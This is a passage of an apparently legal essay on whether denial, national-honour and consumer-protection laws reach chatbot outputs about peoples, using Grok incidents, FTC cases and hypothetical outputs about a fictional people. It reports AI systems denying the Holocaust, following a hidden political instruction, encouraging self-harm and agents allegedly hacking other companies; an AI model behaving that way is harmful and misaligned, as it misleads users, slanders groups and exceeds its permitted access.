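Germany's Section 130 also punishes making denial material accessible to anyone under 18, even without a public audience. This rule could matter more for chatbots, because a denial shown to one pupil who asks about Auschwitz at home could be enough. Somebody at the provider must still have acted intentionally, but knowingly accepting the risk counts as intent. A manager who has seen tests in which the model denies the Holocaust to pupils, and who leaves it available to them, would be at some risk of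 prosecution.

Users who only ask for a denial and read it have not published anything. They may commit an offence once they post it, and the fact that a machine wrote the text is no excuse. German law has exceptions for research, teaching and reporting, so testers such as those at jugendschutz.net can ask Grok for denial material.

Public replies on X are more complicated. Suppose a user asks Grok in an open thread to explain why the gas chambers were a hoax, and it complies. The user has deliberately caused the publication, so a court could treat Grok as the user's tool and the user as the offender. But if a user asks in good faith what the gas chambers were for and Grok replies with a denial, the user had no intent to deny anything. Unless someone at the provider had that intent, nobody is criminally responsible for the denial, even if a million people read it.

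### Human rights limits

European and international human rights law accepts the punishment of Holocaust denial but is wary of extending it to other events.

The French academic Robert Faurisson was one of the first to be convicted under the Gayssot Act, after he called the gas chambers a myth in a 1990 magazine interview. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee found no violation of his freedom of expression. It accepted that his statements could strengthen antisemitism and that the restriction helped Jews live free from fear of it. But the committee ruled only on his conviction and warned that applying the act in other cases might violate the UN's civil rights covenant. Some members objected that the act punished statements regardless of the speaker's intent or the likely effect. In 2011, the committee went further, advising that laws which penalise opinions about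 historical facts are incompatible with the covenant.

The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter about Holocaust denial. Roger Garaudy, a French philosopher, was convicted of denial for a book disputing the extermination of the Jews. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the court rejected his complaint without weighing the restriction in detail. It applied Article 17 of the European Convention, which prevents people from using the Convention's rights to destroy the rights of others, because it considered his real purpose to be rehabilitating the Nazi regime and accusing its victims of falsifying history.

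A provider could argue that its case differs from *Garaudy* because its model has no political purpose and its staff may sincerely regret the error. A court would probably not apply Article 17 unless the company had steered the model towards denial. If Article 17 did not apply, the court would have to decide whether punishing the company or its managers was necessary and proportionate.

The leading case on denial of an atrocity other than the Holocaust is *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015). Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, called the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at events in Switzerland in 2005. He did not dispute that massacres and deportations took place, but he denied that they legally amounted to genocide. Swiss courts convicted him, and the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found by ten votes to seven that the conviction violated his freedom of expression.

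The majority did not decide whether the massacres were genocide. It relied instead on several features of the case:

- Perinçek was speaking on a matter of public interest and did not call for hatred or violence.
- Switzerland had no direct connection with the events of 1915, and about ninety years had passed.
- Nothing showed that his words had raised tensions in Switzerland or damaged Armenians' dignity so badly that a criminal penalty was necessary.
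- International law did not oblige Switzerland to punish him.

The majority explained that Holocaust denial was different chiefly because of the history of the countries that punish it. In states that experienced Nazi crimes, courts could presume that denial promotes antisemitism and hostility to democracy, even when it looks like impartial research. The court gave less weight to how well historians have established an event. As a result, the protection the law gives survivors' descendants depends partly on where they live, even though a descendant of Armenian survivors may find denial as painful as a descendant of Holocaust survivors does.

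France's Constitutional Council has also set limits on denial laws, giving most weight to who established the crime. In 2012, it struck down a law against denying genocides recognised by French statute, which at the time would have covered denial of the Armenian genocide. It held that Parliament could not both declare a crime and punish people for disputing that declaration. Laws that impose a state's official history raise this problem more widely. In January 2016, the council upheld the Gayssot Act against a challenge by Vincent Reynouard, a Holocaust denier who argued that it treated the victims of different atrocities unequally. The council replied that a court had established the Nazi crimes, that some took place in France, and that denying them is itself an incitement to antisemitism.

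A year later, the council removed part of the 2017 extension. Parliament had wanted to punish denial that incited hatred even if no court had convicted anyone of the crime being denied. The council considered this unnecessary, because other offences already covered incitement, and worried that people would not know which statements about debated events were lawful. The same concern applies to AI providers, which can train a model not to deny crimes that courts have established but would find it much harder to predict which disputed accounts a future judge might consider denial.

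### The three test outputs

The original Gayssot Act does not cover Output A, the denial of the Rwandan genocide, but the 2017 extension does, because French courts and the UN tribunal have convicted perpetrators. Two cases in Paris suggest what counts as denial. In 2022, a court acquitted the journalist Natacha Polony, who had said on the radio that Rwanda was a case of "bastards" facing other "bastards". In December 2024, a court convicted the writer Charles Onana over a book in which he called the idea of a planned genocide one of the century's great frauds. He appealed.

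On its own, the phrase "losses on both sides" resembles Polony's remark and would probably be lawful. The claim that nobody planned to destroy the Tutsi is much closer to Onana's book. A defence lawyer could point out that the UN tribunal acquitted Théoneste Bagosora, a senior army officer, of conspiring to commit genocide before the killing began. But that acquittal concerned the evidence against him and his co-accused, and Rwanda's wartime prime minister, Jean Kambanda, had pleaded guilty to genocide and conspiracy to commit it.

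If A were posted publicly, its content could therefore satisfy the French offence, though prosecutors would still need to find a responsible person with intent. *Perinçek* would be a weaker defence here than in the Armenian case because France was involved in Rwanda, survivors live in France and the genocide, in 1994, is much more recent. Germany's section 130(3) does not apply because it covers only Nazi crimes. The broader German offence covers Rwanda, but a single calm paragraph is probably not suited to inciting hatred or violence. As a private answer to an adult, A is unlikely to be an offence in either country.

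Output B falsely accuses the Tarevi of a massacre. Laws against denying atrocities do not cover this, because it invents an atrocity rather than denying a real one. The laws would apply only if the Tarevi had been the victims at Sarn Bridge and a court had convicted their killers. Blaming the Tarevi for the deaths would then deny the crime and slander its victims.

Output C gives the wrong date for Tarevia's independence. It does not mention an atrocity, so no denial law applies to it, no matter how often the model repeats the error.

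## Can a state defend its nation's reputation against an AI system?

No defamation, vilification or denial law covers output C, the wrong date of independence, but a government might still want to stop it. Several countries have national-honour laws, which protect the reputation, symbols or official history of a state or nation. Most claims by peoples fail because no one has the right to act for the whole group, but some national-honour laws give someone the right to act for the whole nation.

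A people and its state can have different interests. A false claim that Poles ran the Nazi death camps hurts Polish emigrants whose neighbours believe it, and it also embarrasses the Polish government. The word "nation" covers both, so one statute can protect a Polish schoolboy in Chicago from contempt and a ministry from awkward questions about the past. Looking at who can bring a claim and who receives the money can help show whose interests a law serves. A people without a state gets little from such laws. If the Tarevi were a minority, their own government might be spreading the story about Sarn Bridge.

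### Poland's crime and its civil claim

In January 2018, Poland's parliament made it a crime to publicly blame the Polish nation or state, contrary to the facts, for Nazi crimes or for other war crimes and crimes against humanity. The maximum sentence was three years in prison. One aim was to stop people writing "Polish death camps", a phrase over which Polish claimants have also sued foreign media. According to the translation in IJL's *Polish memory law*, the offence, Article 55a, also covered unintentional statements and applied to foreigners, whatever the law where they made the statement. Both features would have mattered for AI, and the first might have eased the problem of proving intent. Grzebyk argues in *Amendments of January 2018 to the Act* that the amendments conflict with international law.

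Civicus Monitor records that Poland's parliament repealed the criminal offence on 27 June 2018, after it had damaged relations with the United States and Israel. The civil claims remained. *Protection of the reputation of the Polish Nation* (Skrzypczak, 2019) describes them as having passed "almost unnoticed". Article 53o extends the civil code's protection of personal rights to the good name of Poland and the Polish nation. The Institute of National Remembrance, a state body that investigates historical crimes, can sue, and so can a non-governmental organisation if the claim falls within its stated purposes.

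A claim to protect the nation's reputation is promising against an AI provider because nobody has to show that the statement referred to them personally. Under the civil code, courts presume that an attack on someone's good name is unlawful, and they can order the defendant to stop and publish a correction without proof of fault. If a chatbot kept telling users that Poles ran Auschwitz, an association could therefore sue, and the provider would have to justify the statement. The association would still have to persuade the court that the output was the provider's own statement. Any damages would go to the State Treasury, not to camp survivors hurt by the falsehood.

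### Turkey and Russia

Under Article 301 of the Turkish Penal Code, anyone who publicly degrades the Turkish nation, the state, parliament, the government or the courts faces six months to two years in prison. The article exempts criticism, and prosecutors need the justice minister's permission. Under an earlier version, which protected "Turkishness", prosecutors charged the novelist Orhan Pamuk in 2005 over a remark about the killing of a million Armenians, but the case ended without a conviction. In *Altuğ Taner Akçam v. Turkey* (2011), brought by a historian of the Armenian genocide, the European Court of Human Rights found that even the revised article was too vague for people to know what they could lawfully say.

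A separate law of 1951 punishes publicly insulting the memory of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, with one to three years in prison. It shows that a legislature can protect the reputation of the dead, though this law protects only one man's.

Article 354.1 of Russia's Criminal Code has made "rehabilitating Nazism" an offence since 2014. It is partly a denial law, because it covers denying facts established by the Nuremberg tribunal. But it also protects the state's own record by punishing the spread of knowingly false information about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. Since 2021, Russian law has also forbidden publicly equating the Soviet leadership's wartime actions with those of Nazi Germany. Courts can fine companies for this, whereas the criminal offences in both countries require a human offender who acted intentionally.

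### China's duties on providers

China regulates chatbots directly through its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. One clause of Article 4 bans content that harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or promotes ethnic hatred. Another requires providers to take effective measures to make their content more accurate.

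Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content. This settles by regulation a question that German and American courts are still working out, which is whether an AI system's output is attributable to its provider. If providers find illegal content, they must stop generating it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections and have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

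China's national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) has required since November 2025 that at least 90% of sampled outputs be free of 31 listed risks, including harm to the national image and discrimination by ethnicity or nationality. The suggested test has at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 each on national image, ethnic discrimination and nationality discrimination. A model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question, because a separate test contains questions it should answer, including at least 20 each on China's history and geography.

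Of the four countries, only China has a law that measures how often a model errs, and no injured party has to prove anything under it. However, the standard judges accuracy by "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and the Chinese government strongly influences what is mainstream there.

### What governments have done about AI outputs

In July 2025, the same week it praised Hitler, Grok insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad in replies to users on X. On 9 July, a court blocked some of these posts at the request of Ankara's chief prosecutor, and the telecoms regulator enforced the order. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that about 50 posts were at issue. The court acted under Turkey's internet law, citing a threat to public order, according to The Independent's *Turkish court orders ban on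 Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025), although the order was narrower than that headline suggests. Prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation into the insults, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*.

A second order, made public that September, covered Grok's entire X account on grounds of national security and public order. X had not enforced it when bianet published *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*.

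A blocking order doesn't require an offender or proof of intent, so it avoids the main obstacles to a prosecution. But an order against 50 posts doesn't cover any others, and neither order could block a private answer in Grok's own app. The July order protected two leaders and a religion, and had little to do with the reputation of Turks as a people.

Poland complained about Grok on the same day but did not use its law on the nation's good name. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to the European Commission asking it to investigate under the Digital Services Act. *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe* (Tar, 2025) reports that the letter alleged systemic risks to fundamental rights. Grok had insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, whom it called a traitor. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic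 posts* instead connects the letter with Grok's antisemitic posts. The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok in January 2026, but its announcement focused on sexual images.

China complained on 9 October 2026 after reports that some major international AI models called the Nanjing Massacre the "Fall of Nanjing", according to Global Times' *AI should not be used to distort historical truth* (2026). The Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, blamed Japanese right-wing groups for feeding the models false data. She called for vigilance but announced no legal action against the providers. ChatGPT and its main American rivals don't officially operate in mainland China, so regulators there have no service to suspend.

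In India, publishing a map of the country that departs from the official one can bring up to six months in prison. The government cited this law when it told Google to remove a Chinese chat app, according to The Siasat Daily's *Govt directs Google to remove Chinese app for showing wrong map*. Agrawal's *Govt panel seeks auto blocking for flawed India map* (2025) reports that in January 2025, officials asked social media platforms whether they could block wrong maps automatically.

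A law against publishing wrong maps would not cover a chatbot that declines to answer a question about territory. According to a statement in the records of the Parliament of India, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek would not say whether Arunachal Pradesh, a state that China claims, is part of India. The speaker wanted the government to send China a formal notice.

In South Korea, a complaint was enough to get an AI answer corrected. In October 2025, AI summaries on Naver, the country's largest web portal, listed Dokdo as Japanese territory. South Korea controls these islets and Japan claims them. The Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo* reports that Naver corrected the answer after a professor, Seo Kyung-duk, complained publicly. The summary had drawn on the website of Japan's foreign ministry. Seo also objects when ChatGPT describes Dokdo as disputed,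 according to Financial News, although Japan does dispute it. In April 2026, a South Korean lawmaker called in Google officials and demanded that they correct a misnamed islet in the company's search results and maps (Financial News).

### One invasion under two laws

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939. The Soviet Union invaded from the east on 17 September, having secretly agreed with Germany to divide the country. Suppose a pupil in Perm and a pupil in Warsaw both ask a chatbot on X whether the Soviet Union attacked Poland.

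In Russia, it can be a crime to say that the Soviet Union and Germany jointly attacked Poland. In 2016 a court fined Vladimir Luzgin, a Perm resident, 200,000 roubles under Article 354.1 for reposting an article that said the communists and Germany had done this and started the war. Russia's Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The article's account of the dates was inaccurate, since the Soviet attack came more than two weeks after the German one. But an AI system's answer that got both dates right would still be risky, because a court might decide that it equated the two governments' actions.

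In Poland, Article 55 makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to publicly deny certain crimes, including communist crimes and crimes against peace committed against Polish citizens between 1917 and 1990. When the Red Army invaded Poland in 1939, the Soviet government said it had entered to protect Ukrainians and Belarusians. If a chatbot gave this as the truth and denied any aggression, a Polish prosecutor could argue that it had denied a crime against peace. The content would qualify if the court agreed that the invasion was such a crime, but the prosecutor would still need a human offender.

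A provider could satisfy both laws by having the model decline to answer, or by giving each country the answer its law allows. Either way, the pupil in Perm would not learn what happened on 17 September.

Poland's denial offence has also been hard to define. The 2018 amendments extended it to denial of crimes by "Ukrainian nationalists", but the country's Constitutional Tribunal removed those words the following year. The words were undefined, and the Tribunal found in *Amendments to the Act on the Institute of National Remembrance* (2019) that judges and prosecutors could have serious trouble deciding what was punishable. An AI developer would have had the same trouble turning those words into a rule for a model.

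### Small nations and their governments

The best argument for national-honour laws is that small nations have few other ways to get a chatbot's false answers corrected. Historians among the 300,000 Tarevi can publish a rebuttal, but millions of people consult the chatbot in private, and few of those who received the false answer will read it. Tarevi books also make up a tiny share of the training data compared with what a large neighbour's publishers and ministries produce. South Korea got Naver to correct its answer quickly, but Naver is a Korean company with Korean customers to lose, and Tarevia has no comparable company. A legal claim would at least force a foreign provider to respond, and under the Polish model a court would decide whether the statement was justified.

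The main objection is that governments and their supporters use such laws to avoid uncomfortable history. Pamuk was talking about real massacres. In Poland, the niece of a wartime village mayor sued the historians Barbara Engelking and Jan Grabowski over what they had written about his conduct towards Jews. An association that campaigns for Poland's good name supported her. In 2021 a court ordered the historians to apologise, but they won on appeal six months later. Her case relied on the ordinary personal rights rules that Article 53o extends to the nation. AI models may already be too deferential to governments. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), a study found that major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

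The argument from size also has a weakness, because a provider has much more to lose in India or Turkey than in Tarevia. If Tarevia and its northern neighbour both passed such laws, the provider would probably follow the neighbour's. Small nations would do better with a right to have factual errors corrected, limited to facts that an independent court can check against the record. Peoples without a state should have this right too, and it needs no prison sentences or blocking orders.

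### The three test outputs

The Polish, Turkish and Russian laws do not cover output A, the denial of the Rwandan genocide, because it does not concern their nations or history. Rwanda's 2018 law on "genocide ideology" punishes public claims that the genocide was not planned, and output A contains almost exactly that claim. This denial law also protects the state's official account.

The Polish civil claim would be most useful against output B. If Tarevia adopted the same kind of claim, an association could sue over the invented massacre even if the text identified no individual Tarevi. But the Tarevi could not use Poland's own law, which protects only Poland and the Polish nation. China's ban on promoting ethnic hatred is not limited to particular peoples, so it might cover B if the provider served users in China.

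Output C may be unlawful only under a national-honour law, and even a law like Poland's would probably not cover it, because saying that a nation was a province until 1991 does not damage its good name. A law like China's would suit Tarevia better, since a regulator could treat the wrong date as inaccurate or as harmful to the nation's image. India also punishes statements that question its frontiers in a way that endangers its security, but C is about a past border. Tarevia could go further and make it an offence to deny that it became independent in 1920. A single public post containing C could then be unlawful, without proof of a systematic error. Tarevia's northern neighbour could equally pass a law making 1991 the only lawful answer.

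## Can consumer protection and advertising law be used?

In consumer protection law, the injured party is the customer. If a provider advertises a reliable history tutor and the tutor repeatedly gives pupils a false account of a Tarevi massacre at Sarn Bridge, the provider may have misled every family that paid for it. Nobody has to show that the account referred to a particular Tarevi, or that a people can have a reputation. In the United States and many European countries, a public agency can bring the case.

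However, the Tarevi benefit only indirectly. A family in Ohio might get its subscription fee back, but a Tarevi tenant whose landlord believed the story would get nothing, because she hadn't bought anything from the provider.

### What counts as a deceptive practice

A deceptive practice is a statement or omission by a business that is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits such practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it with a test that goes back to the agency's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, as Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy* explains. The FTC has to show that:

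- a company made a representation, left something out or followed a practice that was likely to mislead
- it would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances
- the matter was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

Free Press (2026), an American media advocacy group, notes that the FTC need not prove that the company deceived a particular consumer. The FTC also need not prove intent to deceive, so the lack of a human author matters much less than it does under denial laws. Section 5 also bans "unfair" practices, but these must injure consumers, and most Tarevi are not the provider's customers.

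Consumers cannot sue under Section 5. States have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce, and most of these laws also let consumers sue. To sue under California's unfair competition law, consumers must have lost money or property, which is easier to show for a paid chatbot than for a free one.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 works in much the same way. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer about, for example, a product's main characteristics, including the results to expect from it. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Under the European Commission's guidance, continuing to use an online service is such a decision, so free chatbots are not exempt. A consumer is a person acting outside their trade or profession, which includes a pupil at home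 but not her school.

In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company had mistakenly given one customer a wrong date. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice, even though it was unintentional and affected only one person. The ruling may not support a claim over output C, which also gives a wrong date, because the cable company's date concerned the customer's own contract, whereas the date of Tarevia's independence is not a fact about the chatbot.

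Moriarty (2026), who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, makes a similar point about American law in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Moriarty explains that the FTC's legal analysis applies to statements about AI models, not to statements by them. The two can overlap when a chatbot describes what its operator sells, as the cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot did in the Hamm case. For outputs about peoples, a claimant has to find a promise the provider made about its product and use the outputs to prove that promise false.

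### Promises of truth and neutrality

Lawyers use the term "puffery" for boasts that are too vague to be false and that no reasonable customer takes literally. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a US appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. "The world's most truthful AI" would probably be puffery too. The European directive also allows obvious exaggeration.

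"97% accurate on history questions" is different because someone can check it, and the FTC expects a company that makes such a claim to already have evidence for it. "Free from ethnic bias" falls in between. The provider could object that "bias" means different things to different people, but a claimant could compare the model's answers about the Tarevi with its answers about a neighbouring people.

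A precise accuracy figure can be harder to challenge than it looks. The Tarevi's expert found the false accusation in 3% of answers, which is consistent with 97% accuracy. Even if the rate were 30% and one history question in 10,000 concerned Sarn Bridge, the extra errors would raise the model's overall error rate by only 0.0027 percentage points, so the advertisement could still be true. A claimant would have a better case against a promise about coverage, such as "reliable on every country's history".

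A company can also make promises about its aims. xAI has promoted Grok as "truth-seeking", which is a vague description of Grok's answers but also describes what xAI is trying to achieve, and the company's staff know whether that description of its aim is true. A hidden instruction to promote a political story would contradict that aim. The instruction behind Grok's "white genocide" posts looks like an example, although xAI could reply that whoever wrote it acted without permission.

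A false promise breaks the law only if it matters to customers. The FTC presumes that express claims matter. In the pizza case, the court found that Papa John's had used its slogan misleadingly in some comparative advertisements, but Pizza Hut lost because it had not shown that this affected what people bought. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails would probably keep using it despite a false answer about Sarn Bridge, but a family that chose it as a history tutor might stop.

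A disclaimer can help a provider if customers notice it and it changes what they expect, but a line in the terms of service doesn't make up for a prominent promise. Advice to check the sources does little, because few people follow it. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by a Washington think tank, cites a Pew Research Center finding that users click on the sources in an AI search summary only 1% of the time.

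### Three cases about accuracy

The closest precedents concern general claims about how accurate an AI product is.

#### Workado

Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to National Law Review, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado claimed to have used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively.

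The FTC made its order final on 28 August 2025, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues* reports. Workado may not make claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It also had to send its customers a letter that the FTC drafted. In the letter, which CyberScoop quotes, Workado says it has stopped making the claims and won't make new ones unless it can prove them. The company did not formally admit wrongdoing.

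Workado's tool worked on one kind of text, but the company sold it for every kind. A provider could face a similar complaint if it sells a chatbot as reliable on all countries' history when the chatbot does well on America and badly on Tarevia. The gaps between countries that Almeida and colleagues measured would be useful evidence. But Workado had advertised a number, and a complaint is harder to prove against a provider that never gives one for history. The order also lets Workado keep selling the same tool as long as it drops the claim.

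#### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, the same figure. Texas's attorney general alleged that these metrics were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

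A settlement announced on 18 September 2024 requires Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). The company denies any violation (Troutman Pepper, 2024). In a statement that Alder quotes, Pieces accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the settlement, saying that it did not mention safety. Pieces added that the industry has no common system for classifying such errors.

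Error rates this low take a lot of checking to prove. If an auditor checks *n* outputs and finds no errors, the upper limit of the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000, someone competent would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors. A provider that advertised the same rate for answers about history would need historians to check about 300,000 of them. It would also have to say whether a false accusation of mass murder counts as a severe error.

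Such a case would appeal to the Tarevi because the provider must produce the evidence. Their own expert would not have to ask the chatbot 1,000 questions first, although the results might persuade an agency to open an inquiry.

#### DeepSeek in Italy

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer rights, opened a case against the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It alleged that they had not clearly warned users that the chatbot could give false or invented answers, known as hallucinations. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the case was based on Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Italian Consumer Code, which implement the EU directive's rules on unfair practices, misleading statements and misleading omissions.

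The Italian Competition Authority closed its case against DeepSeek in return for binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026). GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that DeepSeek agreed to place a permanent banner in Italian below the box where users type, telling them to verify the answers. The authority reached similar outcomes with the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of Nova AI. It found no infringement in any of the three cases and imposed no fines, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). The authority says the commitments also cover what people see before they buy or register.

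A provider's failure to disclose a known weakness was enough to start this case, whereas the American cases depended on a boast. That makes it useful against providers that promise nothing. But a warning banner doesn't correct any of the answers, and it may make other legal claims harder to win, since the Georgia court in *Walters* counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favour.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

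On 9 July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complains about how chatbots answered a request to rank the last five US presidents on antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy group, had put the request to six chatbots. *‘Show us the code’* (2025), an article on the conservative site American Thinker, reports that most ranked Donald Trump last and one refused to answer.

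Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that Bailey threatened the companies with a deceptive business practices claim. According to JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies*, the chatbots had mentioned the white nationalist Nick Fuentes and Trump's use of the word "shylock". Bailey wanted them to give Trump credit for the Abraham Accords, which his first administration brokered between Israel and several Arab states.

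This is a weak legal claim. A ranking depends on how one weighs a president's remarks against his diplomacy, so no answer is false in the way output B is. A single request also can't establish a systematic error. Bailey's best argument would be that the companies had promised neutrality and secretly made their chatbots disfavour Trump, but the rankings alone don't show that.

A weak claim can still put pressure on a company, because answering an attorney general costs money and attracts publicity. Platformer points out that Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies over the opposite complaint, that the Biden administration might have pressured them to censor their AI products. Most American states elect their attorneys general. An attorney general with many voters from Tarevia's northern neighbour could threaten a provider for correctly saying that Tarevia became independent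 in 1920.

### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain within 90 days when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC released a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 1 July 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. It does not appear to have adopted a final version.

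The FTC reasons that users expect AI systems to aim for truthful answers, so a company that secretly steers a model towards another goal is likely to deceive them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that ordinary hallucinations would not break the law on this view, but misleading claims about how often they happen might. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what users expect.

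The proposal would therefore not cover errors that come from training data, but it would cover a provider that quietly instructed its model to promote a story about an ethnic group.

It might also make some providers nervous about correcting answers. The FTC's example of deception is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Replacing a false answer about Sarn Bridge with a true one should be safe, because users expect the truth. An undisclosed instruction to avoid offending the Tarevi could be riskier if it led the model to leave out crimes that some Tarevi committed.

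Moriarty identifies a legal weakness in the proposal. In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC declined to treat pure silence about a danger as deception, because that idea would have almost no limits. The agency now relies on a broad implied promise that AI outputs are free of hidden ideology. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Moriarty also finds the proposal hard to reconcile with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's earlier position. Ferguson had dissented, partly on free speech grounds, when the agency referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. Around that time, state suits alleged that Snap had falsely presented its chatbot as safe for children. These objections matter to the Tarevi, who would depend on the same agency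 to choose their case.

The think tank FDD asked the FTC to go further and treat undisclosed influence by hostile governments as a material omission. Its comment describes "model grooming", in which states fill the web with material so that AI systems will learn or retrieve it. The proposal would bring some training-data errors under Section 5. If output C came from the northern neighbour's state media, the provider might have to disclose that. But the proposal covers only "adversarial" states, so it may not apply to Tarevia's neighbour, which could be an American ally.

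On state laws, the FTC's main target was Colorado's AI act, which sought to prevent discrimination by AI systems and which the state has since replaced. The FTC (2026) argued that federal law overrides an act of this kind wherever the two conflict. Few specialists seem persuaded. Moriarty points out that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by telling users what it had changed. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act as well. A policy statement doesn't bind the courts in any case. Still, a state that wanted to require accurate answers about minorities could expect an argument from Washington. (The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, considers the whole proposal unconstitutional, an objection that belongs with the wider question of free expression.)

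### The 2026 cases against OpenAI

The largest consumer cases against an AI company so far are about safety. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others.

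The states also accuse OpenAI of creating AI agents that hacked into other companies, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and that policy should apply to the entire industry. In November, California also sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The FTC has been investigating too, and CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from both companies.

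As reported, none of these cases concerns false statements about an ethnic group or a nation. But they could help such groups indirectly, because the states have to prove that OpenAI made a promise and that ChatGPT's behaviour contradicted it. If courts treat "safe" as a factual promise rather than puffery, "accurate" and "unbiased" should be easier to treat that way. The states are also asking courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works. That would go well beyond the Workado order, which only required the company to stop making claims it could not prove.

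### Why false advertising law fits badly

Businesses in the United States can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark statute. It covers misrepresentations about goods, services or commercial activities in "commercial advertising or promotion". In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a claimant must have suffered an injury to a commercial interest in reputation or sales, so a consumer who bought a disappointing product cannot sue under the Act.

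The Tarevi would fail on both points. An answer about a massacre does not advertise anything, and a people's good name is not a commercial interest. A Tarevi hotel owner who lost bookings because of output B would have a commercial injury, but the answer would still not be advertising and would not mention her hotel. A rival AI company is a more plausible claimant. If it lost customers to a provider that falsely advertised its model as the most accurate on world history, it could use the Tarevi's error rates as evidence, but any damages would go to the rival.

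### Advertising laws that protect groups

American law has advertising rules that protect groups as such. The Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990 prohibits selling goods in a way that falsely suggests that Native Americans, or a particular tribe, made them. A tribe can sue for itself or for its members and recover three times its losses or at least $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. The Navajo Nation relied on the act, among other laws, when it sued the clothing chain Urban Outfitters in 2012 over products labelled "Navajo". The parties settled in 2016.

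Congress has already given some peoples the right to sue in their own name over a falsehood about them. This was fairly easy because recognised tribes have governments, so a court knows who speaks for the group. Many peoples have no comparable government. The act also covers only the sale of goods, not accounts of a people's history. It might apply if a shop used AI-written descriptions to pass off factory-made rugs as Navajo work, but it would not apply to a chatbot that invented a Navajo massacre.

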